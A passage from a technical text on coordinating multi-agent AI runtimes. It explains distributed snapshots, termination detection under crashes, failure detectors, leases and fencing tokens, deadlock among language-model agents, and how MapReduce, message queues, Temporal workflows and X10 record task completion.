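The counting methods detect only whether the work has ended. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) gives a method for recording the state of the whole system, including messages in transit, while the work continues. The recorded state can also be used to check for other conditions, such as whether the agents are deadlocked.

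The method uses a control message called a marker. Any process can start the snapshot by recording its own state and sending a marker on each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else on them. A process that receives a marker follows one of two rules:

- If it hasn't recorded its state yet, it does so immediately, records the channel on which the marker came as empty, and sends markers on its own outgoing channels.
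- If it has already recorded its state, it records that channel's contents as the messages that arrived on it after the process recorded its state and before the marker.

Suppose C starts a snapshot in the file review and its marker reaches B first. B records that it is passive and sends a marker to A. Meanwhile, A sends B the ten files, and B becomes active and sends its confirmation. The channel from B to A delivers messages in order, so A receives the marker first and must record its state before reading the confirmation.

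A then sends its own marker to B. The ten files reached B after B recorded its state but before A's marker arrived, so B records them as in transit. The snapshot shows that A has sent the files, B is passive, and a request is still in transit between them, so the review is unfinished.

A snapshot divides each process's history into events before and after its recording. This division is called a consistent cut if every message received before it was also sent before it. The poll's cut was inconsistent because A received the confirmation before the cut, but B sent it after. Markers prevent this because a process's marker reaches the recipient before any message the process sends after recording.

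The method requires ordered channels, which deliver messages in the order they were sent. Suppose A sends the files, becomes passive, records its state and sends its marker, but the marker arrives before the files. B, still passive, records the channel from A as empty. The snapshot then shows passive agents and no messages in transit, although the files are about to wake B. Lai and Yang's snapshot algorithm doesn't require ordered channels and takes the snapshot without separate control messages.

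### Why an old snapshot can prove that work has ended

The state in a snapshot may never have existed at any single moment. Suppose A sends B a question, and B then sends A a finding before the question arrives. If A recorded its state before sending the question and B recorded its state after sending the finding, the snapshot can show the finding in transit and the question not yet sent. That state never existed, because A sent the question before B sent the finding.

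The snapshot is still useful because neither sending affected the other, so they could have happened in the opposite order. Chandy and Lamport prove that whenever an event that belongs after the cut comes immediately before an event on another process that belongs before the cut, the two can be swapped without affecting what any process does. Repeating these swaps moves all the events that belong before the cut ahead of those that belong after it. The reordered run starts and ends in the same states as the real one, and it passes through the recorded state.

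Let $S_{\text{start}}$ and $S_{\text{end}}$ be the real states when the snapshot began and finished, and $S^*$ the recorded state. The system could have gone from $S_{\text{start}}$ to $S^*$ and from $S^*$ to $S_{\text{end}}$. For a stable property $y$, such as termination, this gives

$$y(S_{\text{start}}) \Rightarrow y(S^*) \Rightarrow y(S_{\text{end}}).$$

If the snapshot shows that the work has ended, the work had ended by the time the snapshot finished and is still over, however old the snapshot is. If the snapshot shows unfinished work, the work had not ended when the snapshot began but may have ended since, so the detector must take another snapshot.

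The same reasoning doesn't apply to properties that can change back. "B is passive" may be true in a snapshot and false a moment later. Even termination isn't stable if the user can send a follow-up request. Chandy and Lamport handle restarts by dividing the computation into phases and asking whether a particular phase has ended. "The first review has ended" stays true even after the user asks for a second one, but the runtime has to track which messages belong to which review.

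### Comparing the methods

The methods compare as follows for $N$ agents. The delays are upper limits, measured from when the work ends. Every method except the improved ring must also finish any attempt already under way.

| Method | Control messages per attempt | Further attempts needed | Message delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One poll with counts for each pair | $2N$ | 1 | any order |
| Ring of 1983 | $N$ | 2 | instantaneous |
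| Safra's ring | $N$ | 2 | any order |
| Improved ring | $N$ | at most one trip in all | any order |
| Four counters on a tree | $2(N-1)$ | 2 | any order |
| Chandy–Lamport snapshot | one per channel, plus collecting the results | 1 | in order on each channel |

With 20 agents that can all message one another, one round takes 20 control messages on a ring and 38 on a tree, while a snapshot takes 380 markers. These numbers rarely matter for an agent team, and the same is true of the numbers for acknowledgements and credit.

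A more important difference is that the token waits at an active agent, for an hour if necessary, while a snapshot doesn't wait. A snapshot can therefore show an operator in the middle of a run which agents are working and which requests are in transit. The token's wait doesn't delay detection, because termination can't be announced correctly while an agent is active.

Lost and duplicated messages cause the same two errors in the counting methods as in the acknowledgement and credit methods. After a loss, the totals never balance. If B counts a duplicate, the extra receipt can cancel out another message that is still in transit.

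### When the set of workers changes

Acknowledgements and credit can track work passed to agents that C doesn't know about, but a ring or a poll covers only the agents on its list. Suppose that B isn't on the ring. A sends B the ten files, and B sends back a confirmation, which returns A's counter to 0. The first round fails because A is black. In the second round, A and C are white and passive and the counts balance, so C announces termination while B is still reading.

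Counts for each pair would prevent this error, because A would report sending a message to B that had no matching receipt. But the detector couldn't announce termination until it discovered B and requested its counts.

The runtime can safely add workers during a run if it puts each one on the ring before delivering its first message. Adding a worker late has the same effect as having had it there from the start, because a worker that has never received a message is passive and white, with a counter of 0, and would have passed on the token unchanged. The runtime must count the request that starts the worker as a basic message, even if the software treats it as a function call.

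Removing workers is harder. When B finishes in the file review, it has sent two messages and received one. If the runtime deletes B and its counter, the remaining counters add up to −1, and C will never announce termination. The simplest solution is to keep the entries of finished workers until the run ends.

When agents run on several servers, the runtime can avoid most of these changes by putting servers, rather than agents, on the ring. Each server counts as passive only when all its agents are passive and its local queues are empty. The token then needs to collect only the counts of messages between servers. Adding a worker to a server already on the ring doesn't change the ring, so this suits teams that start and stop many workers on a fixed set of machines.

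Software for parallel computers combines several of these methods. DARMA's *Termination Detector*, part of a runtime for programs that run on many machines, uses four-counter waves for large groups of work across the whole system and offers Dijkstra and Scholten's acknowledgements for work that starts at one machine. It also marks each message with an "epoch" that identifies the group of work the message belongs to, so it can detect when one group has finished while others continue. A team of agents needs this if it handles several user requests at once.

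## Telling a crashed worker from a slow one

Every detection method described above depends on each agent eventually responding. If the server running B loses power after B has read four of its ten files, each method gets stuck:

- With acknowledgements, B never acknowledges A's request. A therefore never acknowledges C's, and C's count stays at 1.
- With credit, B's quarter is lost, so C never holds more than 3/4.
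- On a ring, the token disappears if B has it. If another agent has it, the token disappears when it next reaches B.
- A poll or snapshot never receives B's answer.

In each case C waits forever (missing termination). An engineer can set C to give up after five minutes of silence. But if B is only waiting for a slow model, C will then report that the review is over while B is still reading (premature termination).

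### Why silence is ambiguous

A longer timeout doesn't remove the problem if messages and computing steps can take any amount of time. In one run, B crashes at noon. In another, B keeps working, but the network delays everything it sends after noon until 12:06. Before 12:06, C receives the same messages in both runs, so it must act the same way in both. If C declares B dead at 12:05, it is wrong in the second run, but if it never declares B dead, it waits forever in the first.

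This difficulty affects more than termination detection. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg (1996) trace an impossibility result to it. When delays have no limit and even one process may crash, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee that the processes reach consensus, meaning agreement on a single value.

The two runs can be told apart if delays have known limits. Engineers use heartbeats, which are short messages that a process sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If B sends one every 5 seconds and each arrives within 2 seconds, the arrivals are at most 7 seconds apart, so a longer silence means that B has crashed.

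A timeout proves that a worker has crashed only if the assumed limits on message delays and program pauses hold. Kleppmann's (2016) article on distributed locks describes an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds. Programs can also pause for minutes while they reclaim unused memory. Kleppmann concludes that a timeout is only a guess that something is wrong.

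For agents, it also matters which software sends the heartbeats. If B's own loop sent them, a long model call would look like a crash. The runtime on B's server can send them instead, but then they show only that the runtime is working, and B could be stuck in a tool call. Including the time of B's last completed step in each heartbeat would let an operator see if B is stuck. When the runtime and B share a machine, the runtime can check with the operating system whether B's process still exists, without a timeout.

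### Failure detectors

Chandra and Toueg separated crash detection from the algorithms that depend on it. A failure detector gives each process a list of the processes currently suspected of having crashed. The list may be wrong and may differ between processes. Two kinds of property describe how good a detector is.

Completeness concerns real crashes. Under strong completeness, every correct process (one that never crashes) eventually suspects every crashed process permanently. Under weak completeness, at least one correct process does. Accuracy limits false suspicions, and it comes in four strengths:

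| Accuracy | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Strong | No process suspects another before it crashes |
| Weak | There is some correct process that nobody ever suspects |
| Eventual strong | After some time, correct processes never suspect one another |
| Eventual weak | After some time, there is some correct process that no correct process suspects |

A perfect failure detector has strong completeness and strong accuracy. Let $F(t)$ be the set of processes that have crashed by time $t$, and $H(q,t)$ the set that process $q$ suspects at that time. Then a perfect detector satisfies

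$$\exists t\ \forall t' \ge t:\ p \in H(q,t') \quad \text{for every crashed } p \text{ and correct } q,$$

$$p \notin H(q,t) \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and all } p, q \notin F(t).$$

Each property is useless alone. A detector that suspects everybody is complete, and one that suspects nobody is accurate.

Two levels of completeness and four of accuracy give eight classes, but Chandra and Toueg show that only four are distinct, because processes can turn weak completeness into strong completeness by regularly sending one another their lists of suspected processes. A process that receives a list adds those names to its own list and removes the sender's name, since the sender is evidently running.

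Timeouts can provide eventual accuracy. If C suspects B after 10 seconds and then receives a heartbeat, C removes B from its list of suspects and waits longer next time, say 20 seconds. If delays have some limit, even an unknown one, C's timeout eventually exceeds it and the false suspicions stop, though nobody can tell when that point has come.

Termination detection needs more than eventual accuracy, which is enough for consensus if a majority of the processes never crash. In consensus, a false suspicion may delay the decision but can't make it wrong. The Harvard course notes *Failure detectors* call detectors that are only eventually accurate more realistic, given how networks behave.

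### Termination when workers can crash

The original definition of termination requires every process to be passive, so it can never be met if a worker crashes while active. Fokkink and colleagues therefore count the work as terminated when every live process is passive and, for each basic message in transit, either the recipient has crashed or the recipient has recorded the sender as crashed. Processes must ignore messages from senders they have recorded as crashed, because a late message could otherwise make a passive process active again after termination has been announced.

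Mittal, Freiling and colleagues (2008), in *On termination detection in crash-prone distributed systems with failure detectors*, established which failure detector this requires. They proved two results for systems in which any two processes can communicate directly:

- A perfect failure detector is sufficient. With one, an engineer can convert any termination-detection algorithm designed for a system without crashes into one that tolerates the crash of all but one process.
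- A perfect failure detector is necessary, even if at most one process can crash.

Reliable termination detection requires a perfect failure detector, as a small test computation shows. Suppose process B stays active for as long as it runs and sends nothing, while every other process is passive. This computation terminates exactly when B crashes. A correct termination detector must announce termination if B has crashed but not if B is slow, so its announcement would be an accurate crash report. Running one such test for each process would produce a perfect failure detector, so reliable termination detection is impossible wherever perfect failure detection is.

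The conversion restarts detection after each crash. If the original algorithm needs $\mu(n,0)$ control messages for $n$ processes when the work itself sends none, each crash adds at most a constant multiple of $n + \mu(n,0)$ messages. Mittal and colleagues also proved that, under a condition they call realistic, any crash-tolerant algorithm can be forced to send a number of control messages proportional to $n$ times the number of crashes. Their method therefore can't be improved by more than a constant factor when $\mu(n,0)$ grows no faster than $n$.

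Older algorithms can also be adapted individually. *An (N-1)-resilient algorithm for distributed termination detection* (Lai and Wu, 1995) modifies Dijkstra and Scholten's acknowledgements to tolerate any number of crashes. It adds no overhead if no process crashes, and a small amount for each crash. Fokkink and colleagues point out that after a crash, every live process has to contact the root, which creates a bottleneck.

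Fokkink and colleagues adapted Safra's ring instead. Each agent keeps a separate count of messages sent minus messages received for every other agent, and the token carries one total per agent. In the file review, the token travels from C to A to B and back to C. If B crashes while holding it, recovery takes four steps:

1. A's failure detector reports the crash. A was passing the token to B, so A makes C its new successor.
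2. A sends C a backup copy of the last token, with B's name on a list of crashed agents.
3. C and A both discard their counts for messages to and from B. A's record of having sent B ten files no longer matters.
4. The token must complete another trip so that all live agents use the same list. If A and C are passive, their remaining counts balance and no new message has intervened, A announces termination.

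A single combined count wouldn't work, because nobody could tell whether B had received the ten files and subtracted them before it crashed. The token also carries a round number, so if B had passed it on before crashing, the agents would discard the duplicate. The method needs one extra message per crash, but the token grows with the size of the team.

A's announcement is correct under the revised definition, but nobody has reported on B's ten files. Crash-tolerant detection shows only that the surviving agents have stopped. The user needs the whole review, so the runtime must also keep a list of the tasks assigned to crashed workers and treat the review as incomplete until those tasks are done.

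### Workers that come back

These theorems assume that a crashed process never returns. Agent software often breaks this assumption by restarting a crashed worker from its saved state. *Termination Detection in an Asynchronous Distributed System with Crash-Recovery Failures* (Freiling, Majuntke and Mittal, 2006) proves that termination detection is then impossible unless the failure detector can predict the future.

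A detector can't tell whether the work is over if B crashes partway through its work while every other worker is passive. If B never returns, the work is over and the detector must eventually announce it, but if B resumes tomorrow, an announcement today is false. The history so far is the same in both cases, so even perfect information about which workers are running now doesn't help.

Freiling and colleagues solved a weaker version of the problem, in which the detector may withdraw a false announcement a finite number of times, and assumed that no process keeps crashing and recovering forever. The announcements eventually become correct, but a user can't know whether the detector will later withdraw the current one, and the withdrawal may come after the user has merged the code.

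A runtime can avoid the prediction by not letting B resume on its own. It can permanently reject messages from the crashed copy of B and treat any replacement as a new worker that the runtime has started. To tell the copies apart, it can use what Freiling and colleagues call an incarnation number, which a process keeps in permanent storage and increases each time it recovers.

The same idea can make a false suspicion harmless to the rest of the system. Isis, an early toolkit for distributed programs, forced a process to crash if its detector wrongly suspected it. As Chandra and Toueg explain, this hid the detector's mistakes from the rest of the system. But each false suspicion removed a working process, so Isis needed long timeouts, more than 10 seconds in the version they describe. A runtime that can reach B's server can likewise stop B before declaring it dead. If it can't reach the server,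 it needs a way to limit what B can do.

### Leases and fencing tokens

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, describe a lease as a contract that gives its holder certain rights over something until a set time. They designed leases for computers that keep local copies of files from a server. During a lease, the server must get the holder's approval before changing the file. If the holder crashes, the server only has to wait for the lease to expire before making the change.

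For tasks, the right is to work on the task and save the result, and the worker's heartbeats renew it. The holder must stop a little early, because the grant takes time to arrive and clocks differ. In Gray and Cheriton's formula, a lease of length $t_s$ at the server is worth

$$t_c = \max\bigl(0,\; t_s - (m_{\text{prop}} + 2m_{\text{proc}}) - \varepsilon\bigr)$$

to the holder, where $m_{\text{prop}}$ is the time a message spends in the network, $m_{\text{proc}}$ the time each end needs to process it, and $\varepsilon$ the allowance for clock error. If the message takes 0.1 seconds in all and the clock allowance is 0.9, B should treat a 30-second lease as lasting 29.

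This protects the task only if B checks the time. A paused program can't, and it resumes exactly where it stopped. Checking the clock just before saving doesn't solve this, since the program may pause between the check and the save, or the network may delay the save.

Kleppmann recommends a fencing token, a number that increases with every new lease and accompanies every write. The storage system records the highest number it has received and rejects any write with a lower one. This token is unrelated to the one passed around a ring. In the next table, worker B pauses for 40 seconds during a 30-second lease, and the runtime gives B's ten files to worker D.

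| Time (seconds) | Event | Highest number in storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The runtime leases the files to B with number 7 | none |
| 5 | B pauses before it can renew the lease | none |
| 30 | B's lease lapses | none |
| 31 | The runtime leases the files to D with number 8 | none |
| 42 | D saves its findings with number 8 | 8 |
| 45 | B resumes and tries to save with number 7; storage rejects the write | 8 |

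The runtime wrongly treated B as crashed, but B's late write can't overwrite D's findings. Hazelcast, a commercial data platform, offers a lock that works this way. A holder that misses its heartbeats loses the lock, and the outside service rejects the holder's late writes.

The numbers must increase, because random identifiers wouldn't show the storage system which lease is newer. The storage system must also check them, so a fencing token has no effect on a service that ignores it, such as an ordinary email server. In the table's example, if B had resumed between second 31 and second 42, storage would have accepted its write, because no write with number 8 had arrived yet. The runtime can prevent this by registering number 8 with the storage system before D starts.

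Whether a task needs this protection depends on what happens if two workers do it. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that prevent damage. If B and D read the same ten files, they only waste some computing, but if both edit the same program, they may corrupt it.

A short lease exposes a crash quickly but needs frequent renewal. In Gray and Cheriton's file system, 10-second leases cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to a tenth of its level without leases, and longer leases brought little further benefit. For agents, renewing a lease takes little computation compared with calling a model, so the main drawback of a short lease is that D may repeat work B is still doing.

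B may still be running after its lease lapses, so a termination detector can't report that all activity has stopped. If storage rejects B's writes and the runtime discards its messages, the detector can still report that no remaining activity can change the stored result. However, B could still spend money or call a service that doesn't check its fencing number.

### Deadlock

A team can also stop without a crash. In a deadlock, each of several agents waits for another in the group to act first, so none can continue. For example, A may wait for C to clarify the request while C waits for A's report. A deadlocked team meets the definition of global termination, so the methods in the two previous sections can't detect the deadlock.

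The runtime can tell the possibilities apart by recording whom each agent is waiting for and what work it still owes:

| Situation | Live agents | Work still owed | Where the waits lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | all passive | none | nowhere |
| Deadlock | all passive | some | around a cycle |
| Crashed worker | all passive | some | to the crashed worker |
| Slow worker | at least one active | some | to the active worker |

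If each agent needs replies from everybody it is waiting for, a cycle of waits proves a deadlock. When no single machine has the whole record of which agents are waiting for which, an agent can send a probe to the agents it is waiting for, and they forward it to the agents they are waiting for. If the probe returns to its sender, the waits form a cycle. If an agent can continue after any one of several replies, a cycle doesn't prove a deadlock, because a reply from outside the cycle could still let that agent continue.

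Like termination, a deadlock is stable if no timeout or outside message can break it, so a detector can look for one in a consistent snapshot. Waits recorded at different moments may appear to form a cycle that never existed.

Language-model agents can easily get into such cycles. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests them on the dining philosophers, a puzzle in which five people sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each person needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the left fork first, none of them can eat.

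When all five agents acted at once without communicating, the deadlock rate ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose actions at random deadlocked in 13% of runs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, one round of messages before each action barely helped, but three rounds reduced the rate from 90% to zero in 20 runs. Instructing even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left had the same effect, because it prevents a cycle of agents waiting for each other.

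These rates overstate permanent deadlock. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted a run as deadlocked as soon as all the forks were taken and no agent had two, although an agent could still have put one down. They also counted runs that reached 30 steps before every agent had eaten enough. The models are also older, and the puzzle is much simpler than real delegation. Designers can learn more from how much the rules of interaction changed the result for the same model. In the file review, letting C answer questions while it waits for reports would remove the cycle between A and C.

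### When the coordinator crashes

If the coordinator, C, crashes, its workers may finish normally without anyone announcing it, because Dijkstra and Scholten's algorithm sends the last acknowledgements to C and the credit method returns the credit to C. Among the crash-tolerant algorithms that Fokkink and colleagues review, one variant of the acknowledgement method can't recover from losing the root, which is C here. A credit-based algorithm elects a new leader. Another algorithm also elects one, but it requires the old leader and a backup to keep continuously updated copies of the other processes' records.

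The crash-tolerant ring needs no election. Any live agent that has the token can announce termination, and if the agent that should start the first round crashes before doing so, its predecessor takes over. If only one agent survives, it announces termination once it is passive. Each agent keeps its own counts, so no single crash destroys the record.

In most agent software, the coordinator is a model running in a loop, and its conversation history is a poor place to keep the only record of which agents are working. If the runtime stores the assignments, leases and counts separately, it can start a new coordinator and give it the current list. If the old coordinator had only paused, it could resume and send the user an outdated report. The runtime can prevent this by giving the coordinator's role its own lease and fencing token and rejecting any report with an old token.

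The runtime may also crash. Gray and Cheriton's servers have to honor the leases they granted before a crash, and the simplest method is to save only the longest term granted. A runtime that never grants more than 30 seconds can restart, wait 30 seconds plus the clock allowance, and then reassign unfinished tasks, because every old lease will have expired. It must also save the list of tasks and the last fencing number somewhere that survives the crash. If it restarted the numbering at 1, storage would reject the new workers' writes and accept those of an old worker that resumed late.

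## Completion records and restart in distributed task systems

A runtime that saves its task list can resume work after a crash if the list correctly shows which tasks are done. Designers of large task systems faced this problem long before language-model agents existed, and they chose different rules for when a task counts as done.

| Design | What counts as done | Who records it | What happens to interrupted work |
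|---|---|---|---|
| MapReduce | Every task is marked completed | A master program | The master assigns the task again |
| Message queue | A worker has deleted the message | The queue service | The message reappears for another worker |
| Workflow engine | The stored history contains a completion event | The engine's server | The engine retries the step and replays the code |
| X10's finish, structured concurrency | Every task started inside a block has ended | The language's runtime | The program receives an error and decides |

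### MapReduce

*MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) describes a system Google built to process large collections of data on clusters of cheap machines. Each map task reads one piece of the input and produces intermediate results, which reduce tasks combine into the final output. To count words in a set of documents, for example, map tasks list the words in each document and reduce tasks add up the occurrences of each word.

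The master assigns all the tasks and records whether each is idle, in progress or completed. When every task is completed, it returns control to the user's program. This test works because the master divides up the whole job at the start and workers can't add tasks, unlike A in the file review.

A task's "completed" status can be temporary. A map task leaves its results on the disk of the machine that ran it, so if that machine crashes, the master resets that machine's completed map tasks to idle and assigns them to other machines. Reduce tasks write to the cluster's shared file system, so their results survive a crash.

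The master regularly pings each worker and treats one that doesn't answer as failed. But a worker that loses its connection may keep computing, so two workers can finish the same task if the master reassigns it. During one job, network maintenance cut off groups of 80 machines for several minutes at a time, and the master reassigned their work.

MapReduce prevents duplicate runs of a task from damaging the output. Workers write to private temporary files, and the master ignores a second completion message for the same map task. A reduce worker publishes its output by renaming its temporary file to the final name. The rename is atomic (it happens completely or not at all), so the final file always holds the output of a single run of the task.

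Because duplicates are harmless, the master can also create them deliberately. Near the end of a job it starts backup copies of the tasks still in progress and accepts whichever copy finishes first. Dean and Ghemawat measured the effect by sorting about a terabyte of data on roughly 1,700 machines:

| Run | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Normal | 891 |
| No backup copies | 1,283 |
| 200 of 1,746 worker processes killed | 933 |

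Without backup tasks, all but five reduce tasks had finished after 960 seconds, and the last few took about 300 seconds more. Killing 200 processes increased the normal running time by only 5%. This test was milder than losing 200 machines, though, because the cluster immediately started new processes on the same machines.

When a system runs backup copies of tasks, a job can be complete while the slower copy of a task is still running. The user has the correct output, but an operator who wants to shut down the machines needs to check separately that all copies have stopped.

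A MapReduce job can also complete without processing every input record. In an optional mode, if the same record crashes the user's code more than once, the master signals the next worker to skip it. MapReduce provides counters that help users notice missing data, for example by comparing the number of output records with the number of input records. A multi-agent runtime could similarly compare the number of files reviewed with the 40 the user requested.

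Dean and Ghemawat's system aborts the job if the master fails and leaves the user's program to retry, although they note that the master could easily save its state at intervals to allow recovery. In August 2004, the average job ran for about 11 minutes on 157 worker machines and lost 1.2 workers, so the chance of losing any particular machine during a job was below 1%. Aborting is harder to justify for an agent team that runs for a day, because a restart would repeat a day of model calls.

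### Message queues

A message queue holds requests until a program is ready to take them. AWS's *Setting Visibility Timeout in Amazon SQS* explains that when a worker takes a message from SQS, Amazon's queue service, the service hides the message from other workers but keeps it until the worker acknowledges it by deleting it. If the worker crashes before then, the message becomes available again after a set period called the visibility timeout.

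The worker should therefore save its result before it deletes the message. If it crashes between the two steps, another worker repeats the task. If it deleted the message first, a crash before saving would lose the result, and no message would remain to prompt a retry.

The visibility timeout works much like a lease. AWS's *Processing messages in a timely manner in Amazon SQS* gives the example of a 10-second job. If the timeout is 15 minutes, a failed job waits a long time to be retried, but if it is 2 seconds, a second worker receives the message while the first is still working on it.

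SQS can deliver a message more than once even with a suitable timeout, because it keeps copies of each message on several servers. If one server is unavailable when the worker deletes the message, its copy remains, and SQS may deliver it again. AWS's *Amazon SQS at-least-once delivery* therefore advises developers to make their applications idempotent, so that processing a message twice does no harm.

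Suppose C divides the 40 files into four messages and sets a nine-minute visibility timeout. AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout* calls messages "in flight" when workers have taken them but not yet deleted them.

| Minute | Event | Waiting | In flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C adds four messages with ten files each | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | Four workers take one message each | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | Three workers save their findings and delete their messages | 0 | 1 |
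| 6 | The fourth worker crashes | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | The fourth message's timeout runs out | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | Another worker takes the message | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | That worker saves its findings and deletes the message | 0 | 0 |

A program that asked for a message between minutes 1 and 10 would receive nothing. If C took this as a sign of completion, it could announce the end of the review before any worker had read a file.

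Also checking the number of messages in flight is better but still unsafe. A monitor might find no messages waiting just before minute 10 and none in flight just after it. Both counts would be correct, but they would miss the fourth message, which was in flight during the first check and waiting during the second. As in the poll of A and B, the error is combining answers from different moments.

Delegation can also make an empty queue misleading. If a worker deletes its message before adding a follow-up task, the queue can be empty between the two steps even though work remains. Adding the follow-up first prevents this. But if one worker hands files to another outside the queue, the queue never contains a message for the second worker's task. Deleting a message confirms only that one worker has dealt with it, whereas an acknowledgement in Dijkstra and Scholten's algorithm also covers everything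 that worker delegated.

A more reliable test uses a separate table of tasks. C adds a row for each of the four tasks before sending any messages. A worker saves its findings and marks its row as done in one atomic step, and only then deletes its message. If it delegates, it must add rows for the new tasks before it marks its own row. The work is done when every row is marked. Repeated delivery causes no error because marking a row twice changes nothing. A counter of remaining tasks would drop twice.

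### Workflow engines

A workflow engine stores the progress of a long-running program so the program can continue after a crash. In Temporal, a widely used engine, developers write workflows, which determine the order of the steps, and activities, which carry out steps that involve the outside world, such as calling a web service. Ordinary processes run both, while a server stores an event history for each workflow.

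Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* uses a pizza order as its example. The workflow looks up the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes and then sends a bill. To run an activity or start a timer, the workflow's process sends the server a command, and the server records what happens. The distance lookup adds scheduled, started and completed events to the history, and the completed event contains the result.

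If the process crashes, recovery works as follows:

1. The process fails to report back within a time limit, 10 seconds by default, so the server makes the workflow available to another process.
2. The new process fetches the history and runs the workflow code again from the beginning with the original input.
3. When the code requests the distance lookup, the process finds the matching event and uses the stored distance. It doesn't run the lookup again.
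4. When the code reaches a request that has no matching event, the process sends the command to the server and the workflow continues normally.

Replay avoids repeating a step only if the server has recorded that step's completion. Suppose an activity sends a customer's bill, but its process crashes before reporting that the bill was sent. The history shows that the server scheduled the activity but not that the activity finished, so the server may schedule another attempt, and the customer may receive two bills.

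The server doesn't detect such a crash directly. It depends on timeouts, which Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures* describes:

| Timeout | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Schedule-To-Start | The time an activity waits in the queue |
| Start-To-Close | The length of one attempt |
| Schedule-To-Close | The total time for all attempts |
| Heartbeat | The gap between two heartbeats |

A long activity can send heartbeats so that the server detects a crash before the whole attempt times out. A heartbeat can also include progress, such as the number of the last file the activity processed, so that the next attempt can start from there.

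When a timeout expires, the server records the attempt as timed out, but the activity's code keeps running. If the activity sends heartbeats, the server notifies it of the timeout when the next one arrives. Some versions of Temporal's software also cancel the activity from within its own process about five seconds after certain timeouts. In either case, the activity stops only if its code responds to the notice, so a retry can run at the same time as the old attempt. The server discards a late result, which keeps the history consistent, but it can't undo anything the late attempt did elsewhere.

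Workflows can start child workflows, much as agents delegate to other agents. If the parent ends first, a setting determines what happens to the child. Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* lists three options: terminate the child (the default), ask it to cancel, or leave it running. Temporal's *Child Workflows* adds that the setting applies whether the parent completed, failed or timed out.

If A and B were workflows and A returned without waiting for B, the default would terminate B before it read its ten files. Leaving B running would preserve its work, but A's status would be "completed" while B was still running. To avoid both outcomes, A's code has to wait for B's result before returning.

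### Durable workflows for AI agents

Several companies now use workflow engines to run agents. Temporal (2025) announced a public preview of its integration with OpenAI's agent software in July 2025. Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration* explains that the agent's loop runs as a workflow and each model call runs as an activity. After a crash, the replayed loop reads the model's earlier answers from the history instead of calling the model for them again. When one agent calls another as a tool, the second agent's model calls also run as activities.

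Documentation for other products describes similar arrangements. Temporal's *Durable AI* lists integrations with agent frameworks from Vercel, LangChain and Google. Pydantic routes model requests and tool calls through Temporal activities, and Mistral's *Events* describes workflows that replay a stored history without rerunning completed activities. *Introducing Temporal and agentic sandboxes* (Ruhe and Steving, April 2026) presents a version for agents that run commands and edit files in an isolated environment. Each command, read and write is a separate activity with its own entry in the history.

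Developers still have to choose where each tool runs. In the OpenAI integration, an ordinary function tool runs inside the workflow, where replay executes it again, so a tool that posts a comment could post it twice after a crash. Temporal tells developers to turn any tool that uses the network, a database or files into an activity. MCP servers, which provide tools and run independently of the workflow, don't gain Temporal's durability, although the integration records each call to them.

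A durable history also doesn't make the agent's stop signal more accurate. In Temporal's basic example, the workflow returns as soon as the agent's run ends, and OpenAI's software ends a run when the model replies without a tool call. If coordinator C wrongly declares the review complete, the engine records the workflow as completed. A developer can add a check just before the workflow returns, for example that every child workflow has ended and every file has a result.

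### X10's finish

A programming language can prevent a parent from continuing before its children have ended. X10, a language for parallel computers, has two constructs for this. `async` starts a separate task, and `finish` waits for every task started inside its block, including tasks that those tasks start. The file review might look like this:

```
finish {
    async review(files);    // A, which may start B with another async
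}
report("review complete");
```

The last line can't run while B is still reading, even though C's code doesn't refer to B. *Types for X10 Clocks* (2011) describes `finish` as converting global termination into local termination, because the block ends only when A and everything A started have ended.

If task A starts task B inside a `finish` block, A can end while B is still running, because the block keeps track of both. In Cilk, another parallel language, a task waits for its direct children before it ends.

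Hamouda and Milthorpe (2019), in *Resilient Optimistic Termination Detection for the Async-Finish Model*, found that when each task runs on a different machine from its parent and nothing crashes, one control message per task is enough to track which tasks have finished. If task A starts task B, A sends a single message when it ends, reporting both that it has ended and that it started B.

If task B ends before A, the task that started it, the block receives the report of B's end before the report of its start. If the runtime kept only a running total of active tasks, B's report would reduce the total from 1 to 0 while A was still working. The block must therefore stay open until every reported start has a matching end and every reported end has a matching start.

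Tolerating crashes requires two messages per task. If task A starts task B and crashes before reporting B, the block never receives a record of B. A must therefore report B before sending it any work, and B must send its own message when it ends. An agent runtime should likewise save a record of each delegation before it starts the new worker.

### Crash-tolerant finish and its cost

*Failure Recovery in Resilient X10* (Grove, Hamouda and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of X10 that continues after a machine fails. Suppose task C starts tasks A and B inside a `finish` block, and A's machine crashes while B is running elsewhere. The block waits for B to finish before it reports the failure to C. C can then start a replacement for A without the risk that B is still changing the same data. A Temporal retry, by contrast, may overlap with the attempt it replaces.

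In Grove and colleagues' tests, crash tolerance slowed complete applications by less than 8%, not counting the time spent saving checkpoints. The abstract of the later journal version of *Failure Recovery in Resilient X10* gives an average of less than 7% for each application. The slowdown was much larger in small tests of the construct itself, where starting a single remote task took about 4 times as long with a central record of tasks and 17 to 31 times as long with a distributed one.

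Hamouda and Milthorpe compared four crash-tolerant versions of X10 on LULESH, a physics simulation, with 1,000 processes. Each version used one of two protocols and kept either a central or a distributed record of tasks. The older protocol, which Cunningham and colleagues designed for crash-tolerant X10, uses three control messages per task, and Hamouda and Milthorpe's own uses two. The percentages compare each version with ordinary X10, which ran 60 steps in 6.82 seconds.

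| Protocol | Task record | One step | 60 steps, no crashes | Run with three crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three messages | central | +13% | +131% | 54.25 s |
| Two messages | central | +8% | +90% | 43.07 s |
| Three messages | distributed | +10% | +19% | 19.07 s |
| Two messages | distributed | +4% | +13% | 18.01 s |

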